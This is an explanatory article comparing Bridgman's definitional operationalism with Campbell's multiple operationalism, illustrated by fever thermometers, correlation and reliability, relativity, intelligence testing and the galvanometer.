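# Multiple and Definitional Operationalism: Measuring One Quantity with Several Imperfect Measurements

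## Quantities, measurements and the words used for them

Definitional operationalism and multiple operationalism are two views of how a quantity, such as temperature, intelligence or the honesty of an AI system, relates to the procedures people use to measure it. On the definitional view, the quantity is just what one chosen procedure yields. Temperature, for example, might be the height of the mercury in a certain kind of thermometer, used in a certain way, and anyone who measures differently measures something else. On the multiple view, no procedure defines the quantity. Each procedure responds to other things as well as the quantity, so an investigator should use several with different faults and see how far they agree. The American physicist Percy Bridgman (1927) gave the classic statement of the definitional view in *The Logic of Modern Physics*. The American psychologist Donald Campbell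 argued for the multiple view from the 1950s onwards.

### A fever measured three ways

Many parents first check for a fever by touching the child's forehead, even when they have a thermometer. *Accuracy of Tactile Assessment of Fever in Children by Caregivers* (Li, Zhou and Li, 2017) pooled eleven studies covering 3,625 children. Caregivers detected 87.5% of fevers by touch, but they correctly identified only 54.6% of the children without a fever, so they mistook about 45% of those children for feverish.

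These studies used a thermometer reading to check whether parents could tell by touch that a child had a fever. Some researchers took the temperature in the rectum and others in the armpit, and the threshold for fever ranged from 37.2 °C in one study to 38.0 °C in several others.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2022) compared three thermometers in *A Comparative Study of Forehead Temperature and Core Body Temperature*. They put six healthy adults in a climate chamber, varied the air temperature between 14 and 32 °C, and made 1,080 measurements with a mercury thermometer in the armpit, an electronic one in the mouth and an infrared imager pointed at the forehead. The armpit and mouth readings both averaged 36.7 °C, and the forehead readings averaged 36.2 °C. The gap was large in cold air and shrank as the room warmed. This is expected because an infrared device detects heat from the skin, which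 cools in a cold room while the inside of the body hardly does. *Design and Development of a Low Cost, Non-Contact Infrared Thermometer* reports that sweat or water on the forehead also lowers the reading significantly.

A difference of half a degree can change whether a child is counted as having a fever. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Three Methods of Body Temperature Measurement in Children* (Swapna, George and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of taking the temperature of the same 728 young children in a hospital in Kerala, India. A digital thermometer in the armpit put 81 of them above the fever threshold, while an infrared thermometer put 69 above it at the forehead and 44 in the ear. Part of the ear's lower count comes from its higher threshold, which was 37.8 °C instead of the 37.5 °C used for the other two sites. But the armpit and forehead measurements used the same threshold and still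 classified 28 children differently.

Swapna and colleagues hold that no gold standard exists for measuring a child's temperature. The mercury thermometer has little advantage over the other procedures except tradition. For adults in hospital, *Accuracy and Precision of Third‐Generation Tympanic Thermometers With Varying Calibration Intervals* treats a catheter in the pulmonary artery as the gold standard, though it is too invasive for routine use. But a catheter is also an instrument, and it measures the temperature of the blood at only one place. The problem is not limited to living bodies. Bridgman traced the idea of temperature to bodily sensation, which thermometers later made more precise. He concluded that temperature is "not a clean cut thing", pointing out that a thermometer with a silvered bulb and one with a blackened bulb give different readings in the same sunny garden.

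The theoretical quantity, the operation and the reading need separate names. The theoretical quantity is what we want to learn about by measuring, here the temperature inside the child's body. It is close to what measurement specialists call the "measurand", which *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* defines as the quantity intended to be measured. An operation is a stated procedure that yields a reading, such as holding a mercury thermometer in the armpit for five minutes. The reading is the result, such as 37.6 °C. A nurse who writes "temperature 37.6" on a chart does not distinguish the three, and this usually does no harm.

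A multiple operationalist would say that each child in the Kerala hospital had one body temperature and that the nurses took three imperfect readings of it. A strict definitional operationalist would say that the nurses measured three different quantities (armpit, forehead and ear temperature) and that it makes no sense to ask which of them is the child's real temperature.

Psychologists face the same choice with less to guide them. *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* (Green, 1992) retells a story that psychology students hear in methods courses. A researcher wants to study anger but cannot measure it directly, so they record loudness of voice or blood pressure and take these as the operational definitions of anger. The theoretical quantity is anger, and the readings are in decibels or millimetres of mercury. Either reading can rise without anger, because people also raise their voices in noisy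 rooms and climbing stairs raises blood pressure.

### Correlation

Researchers mostly use correlation, a number between −1 and 1, to measure how well two operations agree across a group of people. The correlation is 1 when the two sets of readings, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and around 0 when they have no straight-line relation.

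Suppose, as never happens in practice, that someone knew the true temperatures of five children and tried two thermometers on them.

| Child | True temperature (°C) | Thermometer A | Thermometer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.5 | 36.0 | 37.0 |
| 2 | 37.0 | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 37.0 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 37.5 | 38.5 |
| 5 | 38.5 | 38.0 | 38.0 |

The calculation starts from each value's distance from its own column's average. With x for the true temperatures, y for the readings, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, the correlation is

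r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

For thermometer B, the average is 37.5 in both columns. The distances from the average are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 for the true temperatures, and −0.5, −1, 0, 1 and 0.5 for the readings. The products of the paired distances add up to 2.0. The squared distances add up to 2.5 in each column, so the denominator is 2.5 and the correlation is 2.0/2.5, or 0.8.

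Thermometer A has a correlation of exactly 1 with the true temperatures, although all its readings are half a degree too low. Adding or subtracting a constant does not change a correlation, because it shifts the average and every reading by the same amount. If fever begins at 38.0 °C, children 4 and 5 have a fever. Thermometer B detects exactly those two despite its lower correlation, while thermometer A misses child 4 because of its half-degree error.

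In the climate chamber, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between armpit and mouth readings, 0.26 between mouth and forehead, and 0.07 between armpit and forehead. These correlations are low partly because all six volunteers were healthy. Each instrument's readings mostly lay within 0.3 or 0.4 °C of its average, so real differences in body temperature were small, and small measurement errors could greatly weaken the correlations. A correlation depends on the people measured as well as on the instruments, so the same three instruments would probably correlate much better on a ward with some very feverish patients.

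### Error, reliability and validity

The two imaginary thermometers are wrong in different ways. Thermometer B suffers from random error, which varies from one reading to the next without any pattern. B is half a degree too high for two children, half a degree too low for two others and right for one. Thermometer A suffers from systematic error, which pushes readings the same way whenever the circumstances are the same. One can think of any reading as a sum:

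reading = theoretical quantity + systematic error + random error

Averaging repeated readings reduces random error but not systematic error. If the random error of a single reading is typically 0.3 °C, the average of nine independent readings has a typical random error of 0.3/√9, or 0.1 °C. A systematic error of 0.5 °C remains 0.5 °C however many readings are averaged. Systematic error can also vary with circumstances. The forehead readings, for example, were well off in a cold room and close to the others in a warm one.

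Reliability is the agreement between repeated or very similar measurements. Validity is the degree to which a measurement reflects the quantity it is meant to reflect. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, put the two on one scale. They define reliability as agreement between attempts to measure the same trait by "maximally similar methods", and treat agreement between "maximally different methods" as evidence of validity. Correlating two halves of a test mostly measures reliability, but it comes a little closer to measuring validity than giving the identical test twice, because the halves contain different questions.

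High reliability can be a weak sign of validity. For example, suppose a forehead thermometer is used at the entrance of a building in winter, and its readings differ between visitors for three unrelated reasons. Body temperature accounts for 10% of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean), time spent out in the cold for 80%, and random error for 10%. A second reading, taken a moment later, shares everything with the first except the random error, so the two correlate at 0.90, a reliability that would please most researchers. But the correlation between the readings and body temperature is the square root of 0.10, or about 0.32. Repeating the measurement would not reveal this problem, because the cold affects each visitor's second reading exactly as it affected the first.

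Real data can look much the same. Campbell and Fiske reprinted figures from a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, who assessed schoolchildren's characters both by fellow pupils' judgments and by a word-association test.

| Trait | Reliability of pupils' ratings | Reliability of word test | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Honesty | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
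| Poise | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| School drive | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The pupils' ratings are quite reliable, but they barely correlate with the word test, the other measurement of the same traits. The word test has very low reliability, and random error in either measurement lowers the correlation, but this explains only part of the result. If the random errors of two measurements are unrelated, the correlation between the measurements cannot be expected to exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. That limit is √(0.82 × 0.28), or about 0.48, for courtesy and between 0.55 and 0.57 for the other three traits. The correlations that Kelley and Krey found are less than a third of these limits.

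The two methods therefore differ by more than noise. The ratings may have reflected how much the pupils liked one another, or the word test may have had little to do with character, or both. The figures do not support the validity of the ratings, but they do not disprove it either. They do show that one cannot conclude that the ratings measure honesty just because they are consistent.

The winter thermometer was easier to judge only because the example stipulated how much of each reading came from body temperature. Real investigators don't have that information. They have only readings from other instruments, each with its own errors. This difficulty never arises on the definitional view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), following the philosopher Donald Gillies, explains that a method that defines its concept is automatically valid by convention. Much of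 the dispute is over whether this is a strength of the view or an objection to it.

### Bridgman's gauges and Campbell's questionnaires

Percy Bridgman (1882–1961) was an experimental physicist at Harvard who won the Nobel Prize in 1946 for his work on high pressures. His doctoral thesis was already about gauges, with the title "Mercury Resistance as a Pressure Gauge", according to the Salem Press biography. He later produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before. All existing gauges broke down at such pressures, so he had no accepted way of telling what pressure he had reached. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had to establish one new measure after another as he broke his own records. Understandably, he came to distrust any talk of a quantity when nobody could say how to measure it, and to tie the meaning of a concept to the operations used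 to measure it.

Donald Campbell (1916–1996), a social psychologist, had the opposite problem, because the interviews and questionnaires that social science relied on in his day were too easy to use. He was at Northwestern University from 1953 to 1979 and wrote on research methods, evolution and the theory of knowledge, according to the encyclopedia entry *Campbell, Donald Thomas*. *Unobtrusive Measures* (Webb, Campbell and colleagues, 1966) listed the faults of interviews and questionnaires: questions can create the attitudes they are supposed to record, people who know they are being studied behave untypically, and the only people reached are those available and willing to answer. The book's main criticism, however, was that researchers used these methods alone, when every method has some bias.

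*Unobtrusive Measures* proposed keeping the questionnaire and adding measurements with different weaknesses. At Chicago's Museum of Science and Industry, the floor tiles around an exhibit of hatching chicks needed replacing every six weeks, while tiles elsewhere in the museum lasted for years. In a town where alcohol was officially banned, one investigator estimated how much whisky people drank by counting the empty bottles in their rubbish. Worn tiles are a crude guide to an exhibit's popularity, since floors also wear out near doors and staircases. But a visitor who wants to seem cultivated can mislead an interviewer about which exhibits he enjoyed, and what he says doesn't affect the wear on the tiles.

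## Defining a quantity by a single operation

Unlike Campbell, who distrusted instruments, Bridgman mostly distrusted the words physicists used. For centuries physicists had assumed that everyone knew what "length" and "time" meant, but Albert Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity showed that some statements about them had no definite meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bridgman first seriously encountered the theory through an unexpected teaching assignment in 1914, and the confusion surrounding its concepts distressed him. He wanted physicists to define their concepts so that they would never need another such revolution.

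### What Bridgman learned from Einstein

Isaac Newton wrote that absolute time flows evenly, whatever happens in the world. Bridgman objected that Newton had defined time by its properties, with no assurance that anything in nature has them. Physicists similarly took it for granted that two events either happen at the same time or do not, no matter who is watching. Observers can easily check whether two events are simultaneous when both happen in one place, but they have to choose a procedure when the events are far apart. In Einstein's procedure, an observer halfway between the two events checks whether the light from both arrives together.

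Suppose lightning strikes both ends of a station platform while a very fast train passes, and each strike scorches the train as well as the platform. A woman midway between the marks on the platform sees the two flashes at once. A man midway between the marks on the train is moving towards one of the flashes, so he sees that one first. Light travels at the same speed for both of them, and both have followed the procedure correctly. The strikes were therefore simultaneous for her but not for him, and no further measurement could show that only one of them is right.

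Bridgman thought that physicists could have left room for this result before any experiment forced it on them, just by asking how anyone would judge whether distant events are simultaneous. They could not have calculated the size of the effect, but its existence would not have shocked them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

Premise 1: A concept that physicists define by its properties may correspond to nothing in nature, as happened with absolute time.

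Premise 2: Simultaneity at a distance had no definite meaning until Einstein specified a procedure for judging it.

Premise 3: Any other concept can fail in the same way once physicists carry it into conditions where nobody can perform the usual measurement.

Premise 4: A concept that consists of nothing but its operations cannot fail like this, because it applies only where somebody can perform them.

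Physicists should define each concept as a set of operations and nothing else. Two different sets of operations therefore define two concepts, and strictly speaking, each concept should have its own name.

Bridgman made a stronger claim, that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". This describes what physicists already mean, but the premises support only advice. His evidence was Einstein's practice. He held that a term's true meaning is found in what people do with it rather than what they say about it, and Einstein treated simultaneity operationally even though he never announced a new theory of concepts.

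Even as advice, the conclusion goes further than the premises require. A physicist could avoid the danger by checking, each time she extends a concept, whether the old procedure still works and, if it doesn't, what she is assuming. She would not have to believe that the concept and the procedure are the same thing.

### Length by ruler and by light

Bridgman applied his view to length. To measure a house, someone lays a rod end to end along it and counts how many times it fits. The rod must be at its standard temperature and must not be a magnet. Gravity distorts it if the length is vertical. In principle, one should also specify the rod's path and acceleration between positions, but nobody does because experience so far suggests that they make no difference.

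A moving streetcar is harder. One can board it with a metre stick and measure it as if it were a house. Einstein's procedure keeps the observers on the ground, with synchronised clocks all along the track. The two who find themselves opposite the ends of the car at an agreed moment then measure the distance between them. If L₀ is the length found on board, v the car's speed and c the speed of light, relativity gives the length found from the ground as

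L = L₀√(1 − v²/c²)

For a ten-metre car at 10 metres per second, the two lengths differ by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, roughly the width of an atomic nucleus. At 60% of the speed of light, the car would be ten metres long by one procedure and eight by the other, and both readings would be correct. Physicists today have a separate name for the length measured on board, "proper length", so in this case their practice matches Bridgman's rule that two operations make two concepts.

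Long distances bring in light in another way. Suppose a surveyor measures a base line of one kilometre with a tape, sights a church tower from both ends, and finds angles of 80° and 85° between the base line and the lines of sight. If the angles of the triangle add up to 180°, the third is 15°, and the distance from the first end of the line to the tower is

1 km × sin 85° / sin 15° ≈ 3.85 km

To measure the tower without running a tape to it, the surveyor has assumed that light travels in straight lines and that Euclid's geometry holds for it. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss once checked that the angles of a large triangle on the ground added up to 180°, within the error of his instruments. But Bridgman pointed out that nobody had checked the sides of such a triangle with a metre stick, and that doing so was not feasible.

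We cannot check the distance to the Moon with a ruler, even partially, but we can send a light signal there and time its return. The round trip takes about 2.56 seconds, and half of that multiplied by the speed of light gives about 384,000 km, provided that the signal kept the same speed all the way. Measuring the distance to remote stars requires still more assumptions, such as how a star's brightness depends on its type. Bridgman concluded that saying a star is 100,000 light years away is conceptually a different kind of statement from saying a goal post is 100 metres away.

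Bridgman let physicists keep the same word when they replaced one operation with another, provided that the new one gave the same numbers, within experimental error, wherever both could be used. Surveyors' tapes and light beams meet this condition. But for Bridgman the agreement is only a practical reason for keeping one name. It does not prove that there is one quantity, since a more accurate experiment may always show that the two sets of readings differ, as the streetcar's two lengths do at high speed.

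Bridgman found this hard to maintain at atomic scales. Physicists of his day put the distance between the planes of atoms in a certain crystal at 3 × 10⁻⁸ cm, which they calculated from X-ray data using an equation from the wave theory of light. He wrote that he would be most uncomfortable if this were the only support for the figure, because the theory was uncertain. Other checks restored his confidence. Physicists could calculate the weight of the crystal's atoms from the spacing and the crystal's density, then use the weights to predict the densities of other crystals correctly.

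Bridgman's relief at these checks is easier to understand if he thought, at least while doing physics, that the atoms have a spacing and that the X-ray figure for it might have been wrong. A strict operationalist could say that the checks merely reveal a law connecting several separate concepts. But if the spacing is by definition whatever the X-ray procedure yields, the figure cannot be wrong, and it is hard to see why Bridgman needed reassurance.

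### Intelligence, sensation and hunger

Psychologists took up operational definitions more enthusiastically than physicists did, and one psychologist came close to the idea before Bridgman's book appeared. In "Intelligence as the Tests Test It", published in *The New Republic* in 1923, the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test". He qualified this statement, which on its own sounds like the plainest form of definitional operationalism. He called the definition narrow, offered it as a starting point until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it, and wished that they had picked a more technical word than "intelligence".

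Boring had a practical reason for defining intelligence so narrowly. Psychologists had tested American soldiers during the First World War and reported that the average adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen, which alarmed the public. Under Boring's definition, this meant only that scores on these tests stop rising at about that age. Knowledge and skill presumably keep growing, and some competent army surgeons had scored low. Boring also noted that different intelligence tests rank people in roughly the same order, which he attributed to a "common factor" in all of them. Under Bridgman's strict rule, each test would define a different intelligence, and a common factor would need its own operation to define it.

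The psychologist H. M. Johnson used Bridgman's book more strictly in 1930, as Verhaegh, in *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*, recounts. Johnson's target was Fechner's law, an old formula relating a physical stimulus to the sensation it causes:

γ = k log(β/b)

Here β is the size of the stimulus, b is the threshold value and k is a constant. Psychologists had usually read γ as the intensity of the sensation. Johnson replied that γ is only the number that comes from determining k, b and β. Anyone who thinks γ also equals the intensity a person feels must describe a separate way of measuring that intensity, and then compare the two. Otherwise they are equating a defined quantity with an undefined one. This is a good use of the operational view because it shows that an apparently well-established law contained a claim nobody had tested. It doesn't prove that felt intensity is unreal.

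In two 1935 articles, Boring's student Stanley Smith Stevens asked psychologists to define all their concepts by public, repeatable operations, and promised a "revolution that will put an end to the possibility of revolutions". He wrote that, for scientific purposes, to experience something is to react discriminately. By this standard, a listener experiences two tones as different if she responds to them differently. Verhaegh quotes the psychologist Sigmund Koch, who later recalled that virtually everyone in the field became some kind of operationist within a few years.

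Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, treated hunger as the time since the last feeding. Green reconstructs a method Tolman described in 1936 for measuring the demand for food. The experimenter keeps a rat without food for a set number of hours, then counts how often it runs across an electrified grid to reach food. Repeating this for different numbers of hours gives a curve relating crossings to hours without food. The experimenter can then use the curve to infer the demand for food from the hours alone, even when the rat's behaviour does not reveal it directly.

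Green objects that a rat's willingness to cross the grid also depends on how well it tolerates shocks. Green also argues that if hours without food define hunger, Tolman had no need for the curve unless he was really interested in something going on inside the rat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a largely similar account of Tolman's beliefs, saying that he did not deny that hunger is a feeling but needed something he could control in an experiment.

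Operationalism can be a theory of meaning or only a working convention. If two rats both last ate twelve hours ago, but one ate its fill and the other ate only a crumb, the theory of meaning makes them equally hungry by definition, because "hunger" means hours since feeding. An experimenter who uses the hours as a working convention can say that the second rat is probably hungrier, and can later adopt a better measure. Bridgman's 1927 sentence states the theory of meaning, while Boring, and Tolman in practice, needed only the convention.

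### Objections to the strict view

Donald Gillies objected that if a defining measurement is valid by convention, a strict operationalist cannot call one kind of thermometer more accurate than another. An operationalist can accept this and still prefer one thermometer because it gives steadier readings, is safer, or better predicts which patients will become seriously ill. For a doctor, that last reason may be all that matters. But the operationalist cannot discover that the chosen definition was mistaken. The encyclopedia's answer is that people can question a measurement's validity when the concept has a wider meaning than the measurement, because they can then ask how well the two fit. This is sensible, but it abandons the claim that the operations are the concept's whole meaning.

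L. J. Russell raised a different problem in 1928, a year after Bridgman's book came out. If length by ruler and length by triangulation are two concepts, then so are length by one ruler and length by another, or length by the same ruler on different days. Green considers this objection decisive in *Operationism again*. He argues that unless length is something apart from the operations, agreement between two readings means no more than a thermometer in the mouth and a tape around the belly both reading 37.

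Bridgman could reply that two rulers work in the same way, while a theodolite (the surveyor's instrument for measuring angles) requires new assumptions about light. This justifies extra caution about the theodolite. But he ignored small changes in how one moves a ruler because they had never affected the result, so he already treated agreement between readings as evidence that two procedures amount to the same operation. It is hard to see why he should then treat agreement between different instruments as merely convenient.

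In 1966 the philosopher Carl Hempel argued that Bridgman's rule would produce endlessly many concepts of length and temperature, whereas science aims at a simple and unified account of the world. Scientists also revise their measuring procedures as they discover new laws, which they could not do if the procedures defined the concepts. Wilson raises a related objection in *A Note on Operationism*. Suppose physicists first define temperature by a mercury thermometer and later add a platinum one for conditions where mercury will not work. The definitional view implies that they now have two concepts, yet there is clearly only one temperature.

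For Bridgman, "clearly" begs the question. Two methods might well measure the same aspect of reality, but anyone who claims that they do has to show it. He seems right about this burden of proof, especially when a concept is applied in unfamiliar conditions. But he never explained what evidence would be enough. If agreement between two methods can only justify keeping one name for what they measure, then no amount of agreement will show that two thermometers measure the same thing.

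The encyclopedia describes a case where people had evidence besides the agreement between readings. The English potter Josiah Wedgwood (1730–1795) needed to measure the heat of his kilns, which vaporised mercury and melted glass. He noticed that clay shrinks in great heat and based a scale on the shrinkage, with red heat as zero. The scale did not overlap with that of any trusted thermometer, so he at first kept it separate, as Bridgman would have advised. Under pressure from others, he later converted it to Fahrenheit using the expansion of silver, which overlapped with both scales. The converted temperature of his air-furnace was 21,877 °F.

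The chemist John Daniell did not believe such figures. Wedgwood's scale, converted to Fahrenheit, put red heat at 1,077 °F and the melting point of silver at about four and a half times that temperature. Yet anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that they melt soon after they glow bright red, without the extra fuel or draught that such a large rise would require. Daniell was right, since silver melts at about 1,763 °F. His argument relied on ordinary facts about fires and melting, which connect the heat of a kiln with the heat of a warm room even where no single thermometer covers both. Correcting Wedgwood would also have made no sense if his scale had simply defined its own quantity.

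Some useful concepts cannot be measured directly. Bridgman gave the example of the stress inside a solid body, which physicists can only calculate. He allowed "paper-and-pencil" operations to count as well as laboratory ones. The physicist Henry Margenau argued that operationalism excludes almost nothing if every calculation counts as an operation, but excludes much of physics if only laboratory procedures count.

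### Bridgman's second thoughts

By 1938 Bridgman had conceded that his equation of meaning with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". He now said that understanding a term he used required knowing the conditions under which he would use it, of which measuring is only one. He also fell out with his followers in psychology. Stevens wanted operations to be public, but Bridgman thought each scientist had to perform and check them for himself. In 1936 Bridgman wrote privately that he had washed his hands of Stevens.

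At a symposium in 1953, Bridgman complained that he had "created a Frankenstein". He said that he abhorred the word "operationalism", had only meant to recommend an attitude, and had never worked out what makes an operation suitable. In 1959 he gave up his original aim, finding it incomprehensible that he had once hoped to analyse thinking so thoroughly that no bright new idea could catch him defenceless.

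It may be unfair to call all of this a retreat. Verhaegh points out that Bridgman already described concepts as too "hazy" for clean logical analysis in his 1927 book, and repeated the warning in a review a year later. Green replies that Bridgman needed the strict doctrine whether or not he fully believed it, because a loose attitude towards measurement may be good scientific practice but could never have guaranteed physics against another upheaval like Einstein's. Green seems to be right about this, and the modest version is easier to defend largely because it guarantees much less.

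### Operational definitions as provisional tools

The philosopher Uljana Feest defends the early psychologists, arguing that most of them did not hold the strict view. In her account, an operational definition is a tool for studying something that researchers do not yet understand. They state which observations they will take as signs of it for now, and they expect to revise the definition. Feest developed this account in *Concepts as Tools in the Experimental Generation of Knowledge in Cognitive Neuropsychology* (2010) and extended it in *Operationism in Psychology* (2025).

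Her main example is implicit memory, which affects what people do without their knowing that they are remembering. In a typical priming test, people read a list of words and later complete word fragments. They tend to use words from the list, even ones they cannot recall seeing. Feest told Sutton (2025), in *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, that some people did poorly on ordinary memory tests but well on priming tests, which led researchers to suppose that a distinct kind of memory existed. They had no developed concept of it, so they used the priming test as a preliminary definition. Later research could lead to other ways of measuring it.

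This account of how psychologists work is plausible and makes sense of Tolman's curve, but it defends them by giving up the definitional view. If a priming test is a means of finding out about implicit memory, it may be a poor one, and one can ask whether it measures implicit memory at all.

Another defence is that psychologists may define some concepts by a test, but only while they know too little about what lies behind the scores. Suppose a researcher a century ago has a test made up of memory tasks, vocabulary questions and puzzles. She does not know whether the scores reflect one ability, several abilities or practice at taking tests, so for now she lets "intelligence" mean the score on her test. She can still believe that something exists apart from the test, which critics accuse operationalists of denying, while declining to guess what it is.

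She also does not have to choose her definition arbitrarily. Her colleagues can ask whether it is exact and simple, whether it stays close enough to the ordinary idea of intelligence, and whether it helps them find regularities. The last question depends on evidence, because choosing a definition cannot make the scores predict anything else about people.

She can also partly answer Hempel's worry about endless concepts. Scientists can drop definitions that prove useless and work out how the remaining ones correspond. For example, the Hamilton and Montgomery–Åsberg scales both measure depression, but the Hamilton scale puts more weight on bodily symptoms. Researchers often take a Hamilton score of 7 or less as a sign of remission, and Zimmerman and colleagues (2004) used linear regression to find the corresponding score on the other scale. Such a conversion holds only on average, so a patient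 may be in remission on one scale and not on the other. Researchers therefore have to name the scale when they report remission, which is clumsy but workable.

Gillies's objection is harder to answer. The researcher can study her test's reliability by finding out how much scores change when people retake it. She cannot ask whether the test measures intelligence accurately, because she has defined intelligence as the score. To ask that, she would first have to propose what intelligence is apart from the test and then look for evidence. Someone with a questionnaire about well-being might propose that the answers reflect people's overall judgment of how their lives are going, and ask them to think aloud as they fill it in. If they think about the weather or what the psychologist wants to hear instead, the questionnaire is inaccurate. But a researcher who accepts that the questionnaire can be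 inaccurate is no longer using it to define well-being, and has adopted Campbell's position.

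## Campbell's argument that no measurement defines its quantity

Donald Campbell agreed with the operationalists that researchers should state exactly how they measure things, but he objected to treating the stated procedure as a definition of the quantity. *Unobtrusive Measures*, which he wrote with Eugene Webb, Richard Schwartz and Lee Sechrest, blamed "definitional fiat" for making social scientists complacent. Someone who defines prejudice as the score on a questionnaire has little reason to look for a second way of measuring it, since any other procedure would by definition measure something else.

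Campbell gave a 1969 paper the title "Definitional versus Multiple Operationism", but he had published the main argument by then. It is spread over the first chapter of the 1966 book and the closing discussion of Campbell and Fiske. Neither text numbers its steps, but together they come to this:

Premise 1: Every reading has several causes, and the theoretical quantity is at most one of them.

Premise 2: Designers improve an instrument by weakening the other causes, which would make no sense if the reading defined the quantity.

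Premise 3, which follows from the first two, is that the link between a quantity and a reading is contingent. The link holds as a matter of fact, but it could fail, and people can investigate it.

Premise 4: The readings from any single operation fit many different interpretations.

Premise 5: A second operation with different irrelevant causes rules out some of the interpretations that the first leaves open.

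Conclusion: Researchers should measure a quantity by several operations that go wrong for different reasons, and should not let any of them define it.

### A needle and a floor

The book's main example is the galvanometer, an instrument that shows an electric current by moving a needle. In a common type, the current runs through a coil between the poles of a magnet. The coil turns against a spring, so a stronger current moves the needle further. But the needle has weight and turns on a bearing, so its movement also depends on gravity, inertia and friction.

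Suppose that the needle turns 10° for each milliampere (a thousandth of an ampere). It is slightly heavier on one side, so gravity pulls it 2° too far, and friction can stop it up to 1° away from where it should rest. Once it has settled,

angle = 10° × current in milliamperes + 2° ± up to 1°

A current of 3 milliamperes should turn the needle 30°, but the needle stops between 31° and 33°, so the observer reads between 3.1 and 3.3 milliamperes. Inertia also carries a heavy needle past its resting point before it settles, and an observer in a hurry may read it too early.

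The wear on the tiles around the hatching chicks in the Chicago museum has even more causes. It depends on how many visitors come and how long they stay, but children also shuffle and jump more than adults do, winter boots bring in grit, and one batch of tiles may be softer than another. The researchers used how often the tiles were replaced rather than how deeply they were worn, so the figure also depends on how shabby a floor the museum's staff will tolerate. It is hard to think of any reading with only one cause, since even a head count depends on the attention of the person counting.

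Galvanometer designers deal with each irrelevant cause separately. They make the needle lighter, set its axis in jewelled bearings, counterweight its point and have it move at right angles to gravity. According to *Unobtrusive Measures*, the reading may then reflect the voltage or current almost purely.

If we applied the definitional view to the museum floor, an exhibit's popularity would simply be the rate at which its tiles need replacing, and the museum could make the chicks less popular by laying harder tiles. A researcher who finds this absurd will want the same kind of tile at every exhibit, for the same reason that a designer wants a balanced needle.

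An operationalist cannot justify the counterweight by saying that it makes the readings steadier, because an unbalanced needle adds the same 2° every time. But she could say that balanced instruments give simpler laws. Suppose that one, two and four identical battery cells in series turn the unbalanced needle 12°, 22° and 42°, and the balanced needle 10°, 20° and 40°. Doubling the cells doubles the angle only on the balanced instrument. She could prefer that instrument for this reason, without mentioning any quantity behind the readings.

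Premise 2 therefore does not strictly refute the definitional view. But the operationalist has more trouble explaining why a small weight on a needle should simplify a law of electricity. Anyone who thinks gravity was adding 2° to the current's effect can explain it easily.

Social scientists also correct for irrelevant causes. For example, economists adjust unemployment figures for the season because winter weather puts building workers out of work. The book compares such corrections to counterbalancing a meter. Yet the uncorrected figure may correctly count the people without jobs. The season is a source of error only for someone who wants to know whether the economy is getting better or worse. Campbell and Fiske make the same point about people who tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says. This habit distorts the results of a psychologist studying attitudes, but another psychologist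 may want to measure the habit itself. An investigator has to know what she is trying to find out before she can call any cause irrelevant.

The first two premises make it reasonable to treat the link between quantity and reading as contingent. A strong magnet next to the galvanometer would disrupt the link, and so would a carpet over the museum's tiles. People can also investigate the link. Suppose the galvanometer reads 3.2 milliamperes, then 2.8 after someone turns it round so that gravity pulls the needle the other way. The instrument's position seems to affect the reading, but this assumes that the current stayed the same, and checking that requires another measurement.

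### One eye and two

Campbell and Fiske compare a single operation to looking into an Ames room with one eye. An Ames room has one far corner much further away than the other, but looks like an ordinary room from one fixed point. The illusion works because the image in the eye depends on size relative to distance. A wall 2 metres high and 4 metres away fills the same angle as a wall 4 metres high and 8 metres away, so infinitely many six-sided rooms could produce the same image.

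Opening the other eye helps because it is about 6 centimetres from the first and sees the wall from a slightly different direction. The directions differ by about 0.9° if the wall is 4 metres away and 0.4° if it is 8 metres away. Most rooms that fit the first image do not fit the second. Campbell and Fiske think that readings from a single operation are ambiguous in the same way as a single image, since an almost unlimited number of concepts, or combinations of concepts, could account for them.

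With electric current, chemistry can provide the second view. A current running through a solution of a silver salt deposits silver on one of the electrodes, at about 1.118 milligrams per second for each ampere. If 12.1 milligrams have collected after an hour, the average current was

12.1 / (1.118 × 3,600) ≈ 0.0030 amperes, or 3.0 milliamperes

This method has its own faults, such as flakes of silver falling off or impurities in the solution. But the balance of the galvanometer's needle and the friction in its bearing do not affect how much silver collects. If turning the galvanometer round changes its reading while silver keeps collecting at the same rate, the galvanometer is at fault and the current has not changed.

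The worn tiles around the chicks also have several possible explanations. Visitors may like the chicks, the exhibit may be on the way to the café, or the tiles there may be soft. A researcher could ask visitors which exhibits they enjoyed most. If many name the chicks, soft tiles cannot explain their answers, and the route to the café probably cannot either. Some visitors will give answers that make them look cultivated, but that would hardly lead them to name the chicks. If the exhibit is not popular, the worn floor and the answers need separate explanations.

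The comparison with eyesight makes social measurement seem better understood than it is. We know the geometry by which a room produces two images, so we can work out which rooms fit both, but nobody has a comparable theory of how liking an exhibit leads to wear on the floor. *Unobtrusive Measures* concedes that physicists' instruments embody successful theories, while social measures respond to influences that researchers do not yet know about. These unknown influences make a second measurement more necessary, but they also make it harder to tell whether its faults differ from those of the first. The book requires only a "reasonable belief" that they do.

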